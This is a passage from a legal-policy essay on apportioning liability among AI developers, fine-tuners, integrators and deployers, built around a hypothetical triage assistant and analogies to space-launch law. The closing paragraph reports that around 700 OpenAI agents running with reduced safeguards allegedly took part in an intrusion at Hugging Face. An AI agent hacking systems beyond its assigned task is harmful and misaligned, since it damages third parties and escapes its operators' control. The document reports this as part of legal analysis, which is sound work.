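| Joint liability, shortfall stays with the deployer that paid | 40 | 4 | 30 | 26 | 100 |

The deployer's cost varies most. In the last row, the patients collect everything from the deployer, which can recover only the other firms' own shares from them. Its cost is then more than double what it would be if the firms split the shortfall in proportion to fault. The patients receive the same amount either way, so protecting them is no reason to leave the whole shortfall with the firm they happened to sue.

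Some legislatures have required by statute that shortfalls be shared. Under Minnesota Statutes' *Apportionment of Damages* (1978), a party could ask the court within a year of the judgment to decide whether another party's share was uncollectible. If it was, the court had to reallocate it among the other parties, including an injured party who was partly at fault, by their percentages of fault. The insolvent party remained liable, so the others could still pursue it if its finances improved. If the triage fine-tuner later found another 8 million, the developer should receive 4 million of it, the integrator 3 million and the deployer 1 million.

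Reallocation can conflict with later limits on joint liability. Minnesota now generally holds a party jointly liable only if it bears more than 50 per cent of the fault, with exceptions such as intentional wrongs and pollution. In *Staab v. Diocese of St. Cloud*, a trial court initially ordered the diocese to pay the full $224,200.70, according to the opinion on FindLaw. The state Supreme Court limited the diocese to its own share of the fault. The trial court then used the reallocation rule to shift to the diocese the share of Richard Staab, who was not a party to the lawsuit.

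The Supreme Court rejected that as well in 2014. Foley Mansfield's *Minnesota Supreme Court Confirms Reallocation of Damages* quotes its conclusion that a severally liable party cannot be required to pay more than its share through reallocation. None of the triage firms bears more than 50 per cent of the fault, so under Minnesota's general rule the patients would receive 84 million. If a legislature limits joint liability but wants firms to cover one another's shortfalls, it has to provide for that explicitly.

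A statute that combines a proportionate credit for settlements with reallocation should also specify whether a settling firm's share includes its part of any shortfall, because the patients need to know how much will be deducted before they agree on a price. Suppose the developer settles before anyone discovers that the fine-tuner cannot pay in full. If the developer's share is its original 40 million, the remaining firms owe 60 million, of which the fine-tuner pays 4 million, the integrator 42 million and the deployer 14 million. If the developer's share also includes its 8 million of the shortfall, the remaining firms owe only 52 million, and the patients lose that 8 million unless the settlement made up for it.

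## Writing agreements between participants before launch

Participants who do not want a court to set their shares of liability can agree on them in a contract before the launch. At that stage nobody knows whose part will fail, and each participant can still withdraw if the terms are bad. After an accident, each one can work out what a proposed clause would cost it, so agreement is much harder.

### Claims by outsiders

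The contract should first settle who finally pays when someone outside the project brings a claim. Suppose the triage integrator promised to indemnify the base-model developer against patients' claims, up to 10 million. If the firms share the fine-tuner's shortfall in proportion to fault, the indemnity raises the integrator's share from 36 million to 46 million and lowers the developer's from 48 million to 38 million. The fine-tuner still pays 4 million and the deployer 12 million. The patients did not sign the contract, so they can still claim the full 100 million.

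With an unlimited indemnity, the developer would have paid nothing and the integrator 84 million. Under either promise, the developer can recover only what the integrator is able to pay. If the integrator had 40 million and had to pay its own 36 million first, only 4 million would remain for the indemnity, and the developer would bear 44 million.

Loose wording can also defeat an indemnity. Many American courts will not apply one to the protected party's own negligence unless the clause clearly covers it. A promise to cover "claims arising from the integrator's product" might therefore not cover the developer's mistakes in training the model.

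Under Article 17 of the 1998 International Space Station agreement, the partner states remain liable under the Liability Convention and must consult promptly about any claim, including how to divide the liability and conduct the defence. The article sets no shares and no deadline, so the consultations could end without agreement. However, it lets the partners make separate agreements on sharing liability for launch and return services.

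France made a firmer promise for launches from French Guiana. An injured state might pursue either France, which supplies the territory, or the European Space Agency (ESA), which owns launch facilities there and has accepted the Convention. Under arrangements dating from 1980, France agreed to compensate victims of Ariane rockets launched by Arianespace, the company that sells the flights. An injured state could still claim from ESA, but France would bear the cost. Arianespace then had to reimburse France for up to 400 million francs (about €61 million) per launch.

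A 2008 French law applies a similar split to operators that France authorises. The operator carries insurance or another guarantee for about €60 million, and the state covers losses above that unless the operator caused the damage intentionally. If a launch did €1 billion of damage, the operator would bear €60 million and France €940 million. This protects the operator and its partners well, but it leaves French taxpayers with unlimited risk.

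### Cross-waivers

In a cross-waiver, each participant promises not to sue the others for damage to its own property, whoever was at fault. Each participant can then insure what it owns and does not need cover against destroying a partner's much more expensive satellite.

The partner states in the space station agreement signed a broad cross-waiver, giving up claims against each other for damage from station activities, including lost revenue and claims under the Convention. The waiver applies only if both the thing that caused the damage and the thing damaged were involved in those activities. If a Japanese cargo vehicle hit an American module, the United States could not claim, but the waiver would not apply if the vehicle fell on a house. The waiver also does not cover wilful misconduct, intellectual property disputes, or claims by injured people or their families.

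American launch regulations, set out in eCFR's *Financial Responsibility* (2006), require similar waivers. The launch operator, its customers and the contractors of each must waive claims against one another, and each must take responsibility for injuries to its own employees. The employees keep their right to sue, so if one sues another participant, the employer must cover that participant.

A valve supplier that never signed the waiver can still sue the satellite's owner if a launch explosion destroys the supplier's equipment. The regulations therefore require the party that failed to pass the waiver down to indemnify the others. An AI contract needs the same rule, because an integrator may use subcontractors that the base-model developer has never heard of.

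Agreements about AI need to define damage more carefully than agreements about rockets. The American regulations define property damage as damage to tangible property. If the triage assistant corrupted a clinic's records, a waiver with that definition might not stop the clinic from suing. The space station agreement's definition also covers indirect and consequential damage, so it would suit software better.

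An owner's insurer may also try to sue the other participants after paying the owner's claim. In 1989 a California appeal court held the insurers of a lost satellite, Westar VI, to the terms its owner had accepted. Drafters can avoid this dispute by having each insurer waive its right to sue.

### Caps

A cap limits how much one participant can owe another. Contracts for AI services often set the cap at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months, which may be tiny compared with the harm.

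Suppose the triage integrator paid the developer 2 million in fees that year, and their contract caps the developer's liability to the integrator at that sum. If the patients collect 100 million from the integrator, it can recover 4 million from the fine-tuner and 12 million from the deployer. If the cap also covers contribution claims, the integrator recovers only 2 million from the developer and bears the remaining 82 million. If the patients instead collect the 100 million from the developer, the cap doesn't limit the patients' claims, and the developer bears 48 million after contribution. The developer would then pay either 2 million or 48 million, depending on whom the patients chose to sue.

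A clause that caps liability should specify whether the cap covers contribution claims and whether it applies to each incident or to the whole contract. If a single cap covers several years, the first accident could use it up and leave nothing for a second.

### Exceptions for serious fault

Waivers of claims between participants usually exclude the worst misconduct, but this exception can make the waiver ineffective. In March 1990, a wiring error on a Titan rocket built by Martin Marietta left a satellite belonging to INTELSAT, an international communications organisation, in a useless orbit. Although the two had agreed to waive claims against each other, a federal appeals court let INTELSAT pursue a claim for gross negligence in *Martin Marietta v. INTELSAT* (1992). It held that neither Maryland law nor the American launch statute protected a party from liability for its own gross negligence.

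The space station agreement and the current American regulations make an exception to the waiver only for wilful misconduct. Wilful misconduct is harder to prove than gross negligence, so the waiver still covers more claims. An exception for gross negligence is fairer to a participant whose partner was reckless, but almost any claimant can allege it, and the parties then have the expensive dispute over fault that they signed the waiver to avoid.

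AI firms could reduce the uncertainty by listing the conduct that removes protection, such as releasing a model after it failed an agreed safety test or hiding a known defect from the next firm in the chain. A court could more easily decide whether a test took place than whether an engineer's carelessness was "gross". The list should supplement any liability that the governing law does not let the parties exclude.

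### Insurance the others can rely on

Insurance can let a participant keep a promise to pay that it could not meet from its own funds. If the contract had required the triage fine-tuner to carry enough insurance to pay its whole 20 million share, there would be no shortfall. The developer would pay 40 million, the integrator 30 million and the deployer 10 million, saving them 16 million in total.

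Participants need to see the terms of the insurance policy, not just a certificate showing the amount of cover. The American launch regulations contain several conditions worth copying. Under them, the policy must protect the operator's customers, contractors and the government as well as the operator. The insurer must still pay if a protected party goes bankrupt. The others must stay covered even if one party breaches the policy or the operator fails to pay the premium. The policy must pay from the first dollar, unless the operator has set aside money for the deductible.

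Exclusions are a growing problem for AI firms. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for American insurers, has offered optional wording that removes generative AI from general liability cover. One version excludes bodily injury as well as harms such as defamation. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted a broader exclusion for management and professional liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. A fine-tuner with either exclusion in its policy could show a certificate of insurance for 20 million and still have no cover for the patients' claims.

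Some insurers do cover AI failures. In April 2025, Armilla, a company that assesses AI models, began offering such cover, backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London. A buyer should ask for the exclusions and for written confirmation that the policy covers the planned use. The contract should also require notice before the insurer cancels or narrows the cover.

### The American launch guarantee

The United States combines required insurance, waivers and a government indemnity in one scheme. Congress created it in 1988, partly because of the country's obligations under the space treaties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Commercial Space Launch and Reentry Regulations* (2025).

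The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) sets the amount of insurance for each launch by estimating the "maximum probable loss". For claims by outsiders, it counts losses that have at least a one in ten million chance of occurring. The requirement cannot exceed $500 million, or the most the market offers at a reasonable cost if that is lower. A separate policy, for up to $100 million, covers government property.

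The actual requirement is usually far below the maximum. In FAA's *Part 440 Financial Responsibility Aerospace Rulemaking Committee* (2024), an industry committee said it is often around $100 million and argued that requiring $300 million to $400 million across the industry would be unreasonable and probably unachievable.

The government can pay claims above the required insurance, up to a further $1.5 billion in 1989 dollars. In *Commercial Space Launches*, GAO, Congress's audit office, put the inflation-adjusted limit at about $2.7 billion in 2012. Consumer prices have since risen, and the limit is now roughly $4 billion. Tolliver, Fowler and Merrifield (2025) explain in *U.S. Commercial Launches of Space Nuclear Systems* that the operator is responsible for anything beyond that. The table applies the scheme to a launch with $100 million of required insurance that causes outsiders $5 billion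 of damage.

| Part of the loss | Who pays | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Up to the required insurance | The operator's insurer | $0.1 billion |
| The next $4 billion or so | The US government, if Congress provides the money | $4.0 billion |
| The rest | The operator | $0.9 billion |

The middle row is less certain than an insurance policy. The statute, reprinted in PolicyRisk's *Paying Claims Exceeding Liability Insurance and Financial Responsibility Requirements*, allows payment only if Congress has appropriated the money or passes further legislation. After a court finds that claims may exceed the insurance, the President has 90 days to send Congress a compensation plan. That part of the statute limits the plan for one accident to $1.5 billion and does not mention inflation. If this lower limit applied, the operator in the example would have to pay $3.4 billion.

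The statute and the regulation also differ on whose misconduct matters. The statute bars payment for harm that results from wilful misconduct by the licensed operator, while the regulation refers to misconduct by the party seeking payment. If an operator deliberately ignores a safety order and a victim sues the operator's innocent customer, the customer would keep its protection under the regulation but could lose it under the statute, which prevails. A contract can avoid this conflict by specifying whose misconduct removes each party's protection.

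The scheme applies only to licences for which the government receives a complete application by 30 September 2028. In December 2024, Congress passed a defence bill that SpaceNews had reported would extend the deadline from September 2025. Congress has extended the deadline nine times since 1999, based on PolicyRisk's list of amendments. An operator that plans to apply in 2029 has good reason to expect another extension, though the law does not guarantee one.

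The guarantee is also limited in time and scope. For an orbital launch, the required insurance can end 30 days after the satellite separates from the rocket. Under the regulation, the government then pays covered claims from the first dollar, up to the same ceiling. Tolliver and colleagues note that the scheme does not cover later operations in orbit, such as moving a satellite or docking with a space station.

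### The subsidy objection

The main objection to the guarantee is that taxpayers carry part of a private company's risk, as Resources' *Space Launch Risk Redux* describes. The launch company keeps the profit from a successful flight and pays the government no premium for covering a disaster.

Supporters of the scheme reply that the industry would struggle without it. The FAA's committee credits it with encouraging new operators to enter the market. Tolliver and colleagues report government concerns that private insurers have limited capacity and that some foreign competitors have unlimited cover from their governments. These are reasonable points, but the committee consisted largely of people from the industry, and GAO found it unclear to what extent customers would choose a foreign company over an American one.

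A better reply is that under the Convention, if an American rocket hits a town in Mexico, the United States owes Mexico compensation whether or not the US government has promised the operator anything. For foreign victims on the ground, the guarantee mainly limits what the government can recover from the operator afterwards. This reply does not work for American victims, because the Convention does not cover them. It would not work for AI either, since no comparable treaty makes a state pay for harm caused by its AI companies.

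The size of the subsidy depends on where private insurance stops. The committee wants the FAA to count only losses with at least a one in a million chance of occurring, instead of one in ten million. Operators could then buy less insurance, and government coverage would start at a lower level of losses. GAO criticised the FAA in 2018 for not fully assessing these probability thresholds or the costs to each side. According to the Congressional Research Service, GAO's recommendations were still open in June 2025. A government could support launches without a hidden subsidy by charging a premium for its guarantee, based on the risk it takes on.

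### Defending claims and settling disputes

An indemnity covers the final bill, but legal fees come due much sooner. A duty to defend requires one participant to hire lawyers for another as soon as an outsider sues, even if the claim later fails.

The contract should specify whether these defence costs count towards the cap. Suppose the triage integrator spends 3 million defending the developer under its 10 million indemnity. If the cap includes the 3 million, 7 million is left for damages, so the developer bears 41 million and the integrator pays 46 million in total. If the cap excludes it, the developer bears 38 million and the integrator pays 49 million.

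If the integrator controls the defence, its lawyers could reduce its share of liability by blaming the model, although they are also supposed to be defending the developer that trained it. The developer should therefore be able to choose separate lawyers at the integrator's expense when the two firms' interests conflict. The American government has similar protections under eCFR's *United States payment of excess third-party liability claims*, which entitles it to prompt notice, lets it join the defence, and requires the FAA to approve any settlement the government is to fund.

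A final clause determines who decides disputes between the participants. The space station partners must first consult each other. If that fails, they may use mediation or arbitration, but only in a form the partners concerned accept. Requiring their consent respects their sovereignty, but it also lets a state that expects to lose refuse to arbitrate.

Firms usually accept binding arbitration, but arbitrating under separate contracts can produce inconsistent results. Suppose the integrator pays the patients 100 million. One tribunal sets the developer's share at 25 per cent, another sets the fine-tuner's at 10 per cent, and the deployer concedes 10 per cent. The integrator would bear the remaining 55 million, or more if it could not collect the fine-tuner's full share, although a single court with the same evidence might have assigned the integrator 30 per cent. The firms can avoid this by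 using the same arbitration clause in every contract and agreeing that all of them may join one case.

### What AI model providers promise

Most firms that build on a large provider's model accept its standard terms. The table compares the business terms and usage policies that three providers published in 2025. Providers revise these documents often and negotiate different terms with large customers, so a drafter should check the version attached to the order.

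| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider covers the customer for | Intellectual property claims over its services and training data, and over output for some services | Intellectual property claims over authorised paid use, training data and output | Intellectual property claims over training data and unmodified output from listed services |
| Customer covers the provider for | Claims over the customer's content and applications, or use in breach of the terms | Claims over the customer's inputs, or use in breach of the terms | Claims over the customer's materials, or use in breach of the usage rules |
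| General cap | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months | Fees paid in the previous 12 months |
| Condition for medical uses | A licensed professional must be appropriately involved in tailored advice | A qualified professional must review advice in consumer-facing uses | No clinical use of the generative AI services |

All three providers protect customers against copyright claims by publishers, with certain exceptions. None of these indemnities would cover a claim by a patient who was treated too late. The providers can estimate the risk of copyright claims because they chose the training data, whereas the risk of injury depends heavily on what customers build. That is a fair reason to limit an injury indemnity, but not to exclude injuries caused by a flaw in the model.

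The customer's promise may matter more in the triage case. OpenAI's and Google's terms exclude indemnity obligations from the general cap. If an integrator built the assistant on Google's services despite the ban on clinical use, Google could ask it to cover the patients' claims in full. If the promise were enforceable and covered the model's own flaws, the developer's 48 million would move to the integrator, which would bear 84 million. The integrator could have accepted this indemnity by clicking "I agree", even if it had negotiated hard over a much smaller one of 10 million.

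Caps that favour the seller are common in the wider market. Olga Mack's 2025 article for CodeX, Stanford's centre for legal technology, used data from the contract-analysis firm TermScout. It reported that 88 per cent of AI vendors capped their own liability, while only 38 per cent capped the customer's. These figures cover standard terms, not the terms large customers negotiate. A small clinic or software firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

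### Colorado's ban on some indemnities

Legislators can stop participants from shifting certain liabilities by contract. Colorado's Senate Bill 26-189 voids clauses that promise to indemnify, defend or hold harmless a developer or deployer for its own discriminatory acts or omissions in the important decisions the law covers.

Suppose a clinic uses an AI tool to screen applicants for nursing jobs, and the tool unlawfully favours one ethnic group. A court awards 10 million in damages and assigns 6 million to the developer and 4 million to the clinic. If the clinic had promised to cover all claims against the developer, it would have to pay the whole 10 million without the new law. Under the new law the promise is void, so the developer has to pay its own 6 million.

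The developer may still claim on its insurance, because the law expressly exempts insurance. An insurer can spread the cost over many customers and raise the premium of one that keeps discriminating, while a small deployer that signed a developer's standard terms can do neither.

The ban has an exception that lets a deployer indemnify a developer for a use the developer did not intend, market, configure or contract for, if the developer supplied the documentation the law requires. The developer is not liable under the section for such a use anyway, so the exception is probably most useful for covering the cost of defending a lawsuit.

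Liability caps are harder to classify. The ban covers any clause that has "the effect of" holding a party harmless, and a cap of 12 months' fees could have nearly that effect if it also limited contribution. But the law preserves other commercial terms between businesses, so a court will have to decide how low a cap can go before the ban applies.

*Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law* (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026) advises companies to review their AI vendor contracts immediately. The law has no exception for older contracts, so an indemnity signed in 2025 could fail when a claimant challenges a decision made in 2027.

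### The EU's waiver for small software makers

The EU's new product liability directive leaves firms some freedom to divide the cost among themselves, but their contracts cannot limit what they owe the injured person. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that the directive does not cover purely financial losses. On 13 October 2026, the bank JPMorgan Chase warned customers that they would bear the losses if they gave an AI agent their login details.

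Article 12 of the directive also lets a manufacturer that builds another firm's software into its product agree by contract to give up its right of recourse against that firm. The software maker must have been a small or micro enterprise when it put the software on the market. A small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and an annual turnover or balance sheet of at most €10 million, counting the companies linked to it. The rule lets a start-up supply a large manufacturer without risking bankruptcy over one defect.

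Suppose the triage fine-tuner qualifies and the integrator has waived recourse against it. The patients collect 100 million from the integrator, which can no longer recover the 4 million that the fine-tuner could have paid. The integrator should bear that sum alone, because the developer and the deployer did not agree to the waiver. The integrator's burden therefore rises from 36 million to 40 million, while the developer still bears 48 million and the deployer 12 million.

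The waiver costs the integrator much more if the fine-tuner is fully insured. The integrator then gives up 20 million that an insurer would have paid, so it bears 50 million instead of 30 million. It would do better to waive recourse only for sums above the fine-tuner's insurance. The fine-tuner would still avoid bankruptcy, and its insurer would still have to pay.

A waiver of recourse does not stop the patients from suing the fine-tuner directly. For protection against those suits, the fine-tuner would also need an indemnity from the integrator. The special rule does not cover a large base-model developer, which would have to rely on national contract law for similar protection.

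## Establishing what each layer contributed

Before a court can assign each triage firm a percentage of the liability, it needs findings about what each firm did and how that affected the patients. The patients know only that the assistant told them to wait. The firms hold nearly all the other evidence, and each has a reason to release the parts that implicate someone else.

### The evidence in each layer

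| Firm | Records it should hold | What they could show in the triage case |
|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Training methods, test results, known weaknesses | Whether it knew that the model sounded certain when information was missing |
| Fine-tuner | Training examples, settings, tests before and after training | How many patients with unusual symptoms the records included, and whether anyone tested for them |
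| Integrator | Every version of the instructions, tool permissions and safeguards | Why it set the nurse rule where it did, and whether it had tried a stricter one |
| Deployer | Use logs, staff rotas, notes of human checks | Whether a nurse saw the ranking and had time to question it |

A failure may start in one layer and become visible in another. *LAAF* (2026), a survey of accountability for language models, groups harms by the stage at which they originate and warns that a harm nobody addresses at one stage can resurface at the next. Suppose the clinic's log shows that the nurse rule failed to call anyone. The cause could be the model's training, even though the integrator seems responsible, if the rule relied on the model's own estimate of how sure it was and training made those estimates too high. *SETA* (2026), which proposes a statistical method for tracing faults in systems with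 several AI components, warns that blaming the first component to fail may be misleading.

Firms also know little about one another. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", meaning that a firm can see little of the supply chain beyond its own contractual partners. A clinic may deal only with the integrator and never learn who fine-tuned the model. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), suppliers most likely keep what they know about risks to themselves for commercial reasons, and some risks arise only when several firms' technologies interact. When harm results from such an interaction, no firm's files contain the explanation, so someone has to test the complete product.

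*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests holding whoever controls a layer liable for its failures, even if the records name a firm further down the chain as the system's owner. This would protect a clinic from liability for training it could not influence. The approach is less useful when two layers fail only in combination, as the overconfident base model and the thin fine-tuning records may have done.

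### Who can demand the records

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand relevant documents from the other and can subpoena outsiders. Patients who sue only the integrator can therefore still seek the developer's test results. The EU's new product liability directive entitles injured people to the defendant's evidence once they have presented enough to make their claim plausible. The court limits disclosure to what is necessary and proportionate, protects trade secrets, and can require the defendant to present technical material in an understandable form.

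That right helps people who claim compensation for a defective product, but an integrator that has paid the patients and wants contribution from the developer must rely on national procedure or its contracts. Contracts between participants should therefore require each firm to keep the version of its layer that was running at the time of an accident and to make it available for testing afterward.

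Firms may also delete evidence before anyone asks for it. The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems require firms to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but the Product Liability Directive generally gives an injured person three years to sue. A patient who discovers the harm after a year may find that the firm has already deleted the log. Legislators should make firms keep logs for as long as people can sue.

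A surviving log may still be hard to trust. Du and Chen point out in *Audita* (2026) that ordinary logs do not establish who wrote an entry, the order of the entries, or whether any are missing. In their system, each component signs its messages, and a sealed record reveals later changes. If someone deletes an entry, the system reports the gap and the resulting uncertainty, so a firm cannot clear itself by destroying evidence.

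### Rerunning the case with one layer replaced

Experts can test what a layer contributed by changing it and running the same case again. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines such a test for AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks in several steps. An investigator replaces one step in a failed run, keeps the earlier steps unchanged and reruns the later ones. If the failure disappears, the replaced step counts as responsible.

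The same method works for a whole layer. In the triage case, experts could rerun the patients' original messages through the assistant with the base model in place of the fine-tuned one, or with a stricter nurse rule. They could also test the base model on the uses its developer intended. If it sounds just as certain in those uses when facts are missing, the developer cannot blame the medical use.

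The result depends on the replacement. The untuned model may not be able to apply the urgency scale and could fail for that new reason. A fairer replacement is the model that the fine-tuner would have produced with a better mix of records. *CausalFlow* defines a step as responsible if any attempted replacement prevents the failure, so an investigator who tries more replacements may find more responsible steps. A court should instead ask what a careful firm would have used.

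In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) compared how often eight chat models complied with harmful requests before and after fine-tuning on harmless data, using 138 fine-tuned versions. One version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, complied with 0.7 per cent of the requests before fine-tuning. After training on any of three general sets of instructions, it complied with 34 to 59 per cent. After training on school maths problems or medical exam questions, it complied with between 0.3 and 1.4 per cent.

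Training on the maths problems raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 percentage points in one model, OLMo-2-13B, but had no comparable effect on the other seven. If OLMo-2-13B caused harm, its developer could correctly argue that the model was safe until the fine-tuner trained it. The fine-tuner could correctly reply that the same training would have left the other models almost unchanged.

One rerun is rarely enough, because chance affects both training and answers. When Cao and colleagues repeated the same training with different random starting points, harmful compliance typically differed by 5 points, and in one case by 26. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) deals with chance in the answers by resampling a step and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. *HANSARD* (2026) sets out what a firm must record to make a rerun possible, including the random seeds, the exact model version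 and every response from an outside tool. If an exact rerun is impossible, *HANSARD* uses many approximate ones and reports a range.

The deployer's contribution depends on how nurses respond when they are busy, so a court would have to compare clinics that used the same assistant with different numbers of staff, or rely on testimony.

### Why the results are not shares

Suppose experts rerun the conversations of 200 patients whom the assistant wrongly told to wait. With better fine-tuning records, 170 of them get urgent care in time. With the original model and a stricter nurse rule, 180 do. These counts add up to 350, more than the 200 delays, because either change alone would have been enough for at least 150 patients.

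The fine-tuner and the integrator were therefore both necessary causes of most of the harm. An expert could scale the two figures down to 49 and 51 per cent, but those numbers would not reflect blame. To prevent the harm, the integrator might have needed only to change one setting, while the fine-tuner might have needed records that no hospital would sell. The reruns supply only some of the inputs for dividing liability, and the court still has to choose the formula.

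Replacing one layer at a time also misses cases in which either of two failings would have caused the delay on its own. *HANSARD* therefore tests what happens when several agents are removed together, and measures the responsibility that remains when no single agent was decisive. Otherwise, a firm could hide its role by spreading a harmful act across many agents.

Du and Chen grade causes on a scale from 0 to 1. A component scores 1 if removing it alone would have prevented the harm. If two components were each sufficient to cause the harm, each scores a half. The scores of two necessary causes therefore add up to 2. Du and Chen state that these grades are not shares of liability, and they leave the division of liability to courts.

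The researchers tested the method on groups of language models that solved maths problems, in which several models proposed answers and another combined them. Of 145 failures, 138 had joint causes, usually because the combining model had also failed to carry out a duty that would have prevented the error. The figure is high partly because the researchers gave that model such a duty. When they kept the causal facts the same and changed only the duties, the findings of culpability changed in about 70 per cent of cases. An expert therefore cannot tell a court which firm fell short until legislators or contract drafters have defined what each layer must check.

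Having an AI read the logs and name the culprit would be cheaper but unreliable. Du and Chen gave language models 300 simulated accidents that were nobody's fault. The models named a culprit every time, even though the prompt let them answer that there was none. Du and Chen's own method never named one, but they had designed the simulation and defined its correct answers, so real accidents would be a harder test.

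### Presumptions and reversed burdens

Reruns are impossible if a firm has deleted its logs or retired the model. A presumption can help by letting a court treat one fact as proved once the claimant has proved another, easier one. Under the EU directive, a court presumes that a product was defective if the defendant withholds relevant evidence, if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes causation. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the patients need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

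*Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) proposes a broader rule for the United States. If an AI system caused a foreseeable kind of harm, the court would presume a defect. The company would then have to show that it took adequate care and that no reasonable alternative design could have reduced the risk. Delayed treatment is an obvious risk of a triage assistant, so the patients would have to prove little more than that the assistant delayed their treatment. The integrator would struggle to rebut the presumption, because a stricter nurse rule would nearly always reduce the risk. The integrator would have to argue that such a rule was unreasonable because of the extra nursing time it required.

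A milder approach keeps fault as the basis of liability and changes only how it is proved. A report that Mozilla commissioned from the law professor Beatriz Botero Arcila recommends that firms along the chain share responsibility if they were at fault, with an eased or reversed burden of proof and better access to evidence. It would reserve stricter liability for some cases. Fault-based liability suits AI products with many small contributors, since a careful fine-tuner could still avoid liability.

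These rules help the patients more than they help a firm seeking contribution. If all four triage firms must disprove a failing and none can, the court must presume four failings without knowing how large each was. If a firm loses or withholds records that its role required it to keep, the court should also presume in contribution claims that the firm's layer helped cause the harm, though it would still decide how much. A small fine-tuner could reasonably object that it never knew which records to keep, so a statute should list them for each role.

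### Clean-up law and compensation funds

Hilbert also draws on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up contaminated sites. He says it makes each contributing party liable for its share unless that party proves otherwise. American courts usually go further and make a polluter pay the entire cost unless it can prove a reasonable basis for dividing the harm.

*Burlington Northern v. United States* (2009) shows how rough that basis can be. Two railway companies had owned part of a contaminated site. The trial court multiplied the proportion of the site they had owned (19 per cent), the proportion of the time their land was in use (45 per cent) and the proportion of the contamination due to the chemicals spilled there (two thirds), which gave about 6 per cent. It raised this by half to allow for error, setting the railways' share at 9 per cent, and the Supreme Court accepted that figure.

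If a clinic had switched between two base models, a court could similarly divide liability by the number of patients each one ranked. This method works when contributions are separate in time or place, but it would not help divide liability between four layers that all affected every patient.

A compensation fund can pay the injured party without calculating what each layer contributed. Hilbert's main example is the American vaccine fund, which is funded by a tax on every dose. For some injuries, the fund presumes that the vaccine was the cause unless someone proves otherwise. He reports that about 60 per cent of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. He also suggests pooled insurance like that of nuclear operators, and sees such schemes as an addition to fault-based liability.

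An AI fund would be harder to finance fairly than a vaccine fund. Doses of a vaccine carry similar risks, but a conversation about chest pain is riskier than one about homework, so the levy would have to vary with the use. Also, if the fund paid without investigating, nobody would have a reason to find out which layer had failed. It should therefore have the right to inspect the firms' records and recover money from those at fault.

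### Mock jurors and fault assigned to the AI

Even with good evidence, jurors may assign fault to the AI itself, which has no money and cannot be a defendant. Nguyen and colleagues tested who people blame instead when the law does not let them assign fault to the AI. They recruited 199 people in the United States through an online research platform and gave each person two of four invented cases. In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued the AI's user and the company behind it.

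| Case | What happened |
|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan cloned an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them AI, and a scammer used a recording to trick her husband into paying |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet and a friend's advice to fast, ignoring the AI's warning to see a doctor |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel, and the AI later reproduced parts of it for other users |
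| Data loss | An AI told to fix a slow website deleted another business's records from a shared server |

In the first phase, participants divided fault among the victim, the user, the company and the AI. About 36 per cent of them gave the AI some fault in at least one case. They did so in nearly four in ten answers about the manuscript and the lost data, where the company's system had contributed to the harm. The proportion was much lower in the other two cases, which the researchers had written so that the system did not contribute.

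In the second phase, the researchers explained that an AI is not a legal person and asked participants to divide the fault again without it. One participant had first assigned 10 per cent to the author of the manuscript, 40 to the company, 35 to the editor and 15 to the AI. Without the AI, the participant assigned 25 per cent to the author, 30 to the company and 45 to the editor. The company would have had 55 per cent if it had taken over the AI's share. If the law reduces compensation by the victim's own share of fault, the author would receive $75,000 for a $100,000 loss instead of $90,000.

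The researchers measured this shift in two ways. The first assumes that the company should take over all the AI's fault, and by that measure the victim or user received some of the AI's fault in 73 per cent of the answers that had blamed the AI. The second scales up everyone else's original share in proportion and counts only cases where the victim or user received more than that, which were 27 per cent of those answers. The lower figure is better evidence that people shift blame onto victims and users, because the higher one includes people who kept the remaining shares in proportion.

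In the third phase, participants learned how the law would turn their percentages into payments, and a calculator showed the amounts as they typed. Some learned a rule with a threshold, such as one that makes a company liable for the whole award once its fault reaches 51 per cent. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 answers from participants who had not learned such a rule.

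None of the four threshold rules had a statistically clear effect on its own, but together they raised the proportion of findings on the victim's side of a threshold by about 4 percentage points. One participant increased the company's fault from 10 to exactly 51 per cent, assuming that the company had led the editor to believe the manuscript would be safe, although nothing in the case description supported this. None of the participants who crossed a threshold gave the money as the reason.

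Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could make negligent deployers and users jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help a victim. Such a rule would help if fault had shifted from the AI to a user who could not pay, but not if it had shifted to the victim. The evidence that the risk is low is also imprecise. For the 51 per cent rule, the results are compatible with anything from a slight fall to a rise of 15 points in findings that favour the victim.

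The participants also differed from typical jurors. All had a university degree and experience of online studies, and they judged one-paragraph cases without hearing witnesses or discussing the verdict. No comparison group repeated the task with the AI still on the list, so some of the changes in the second phase may just be second thoughts.

The experiment's main limitation for layered products is that it treated the developer and the deployer as one company, so it cannot show whether jurors would shift the AI's fault to the base-model developer, the integrator or the clinic.

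### The dispute over "rogue" agents

A similar argument followed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) describes a complaint alleging that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part. NPR's headline, *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models gone rogue*, summarizes a common understanding of the company's first account. In a later statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, OpenAI acknowledged that the models were running with reduced safeguards but described their actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

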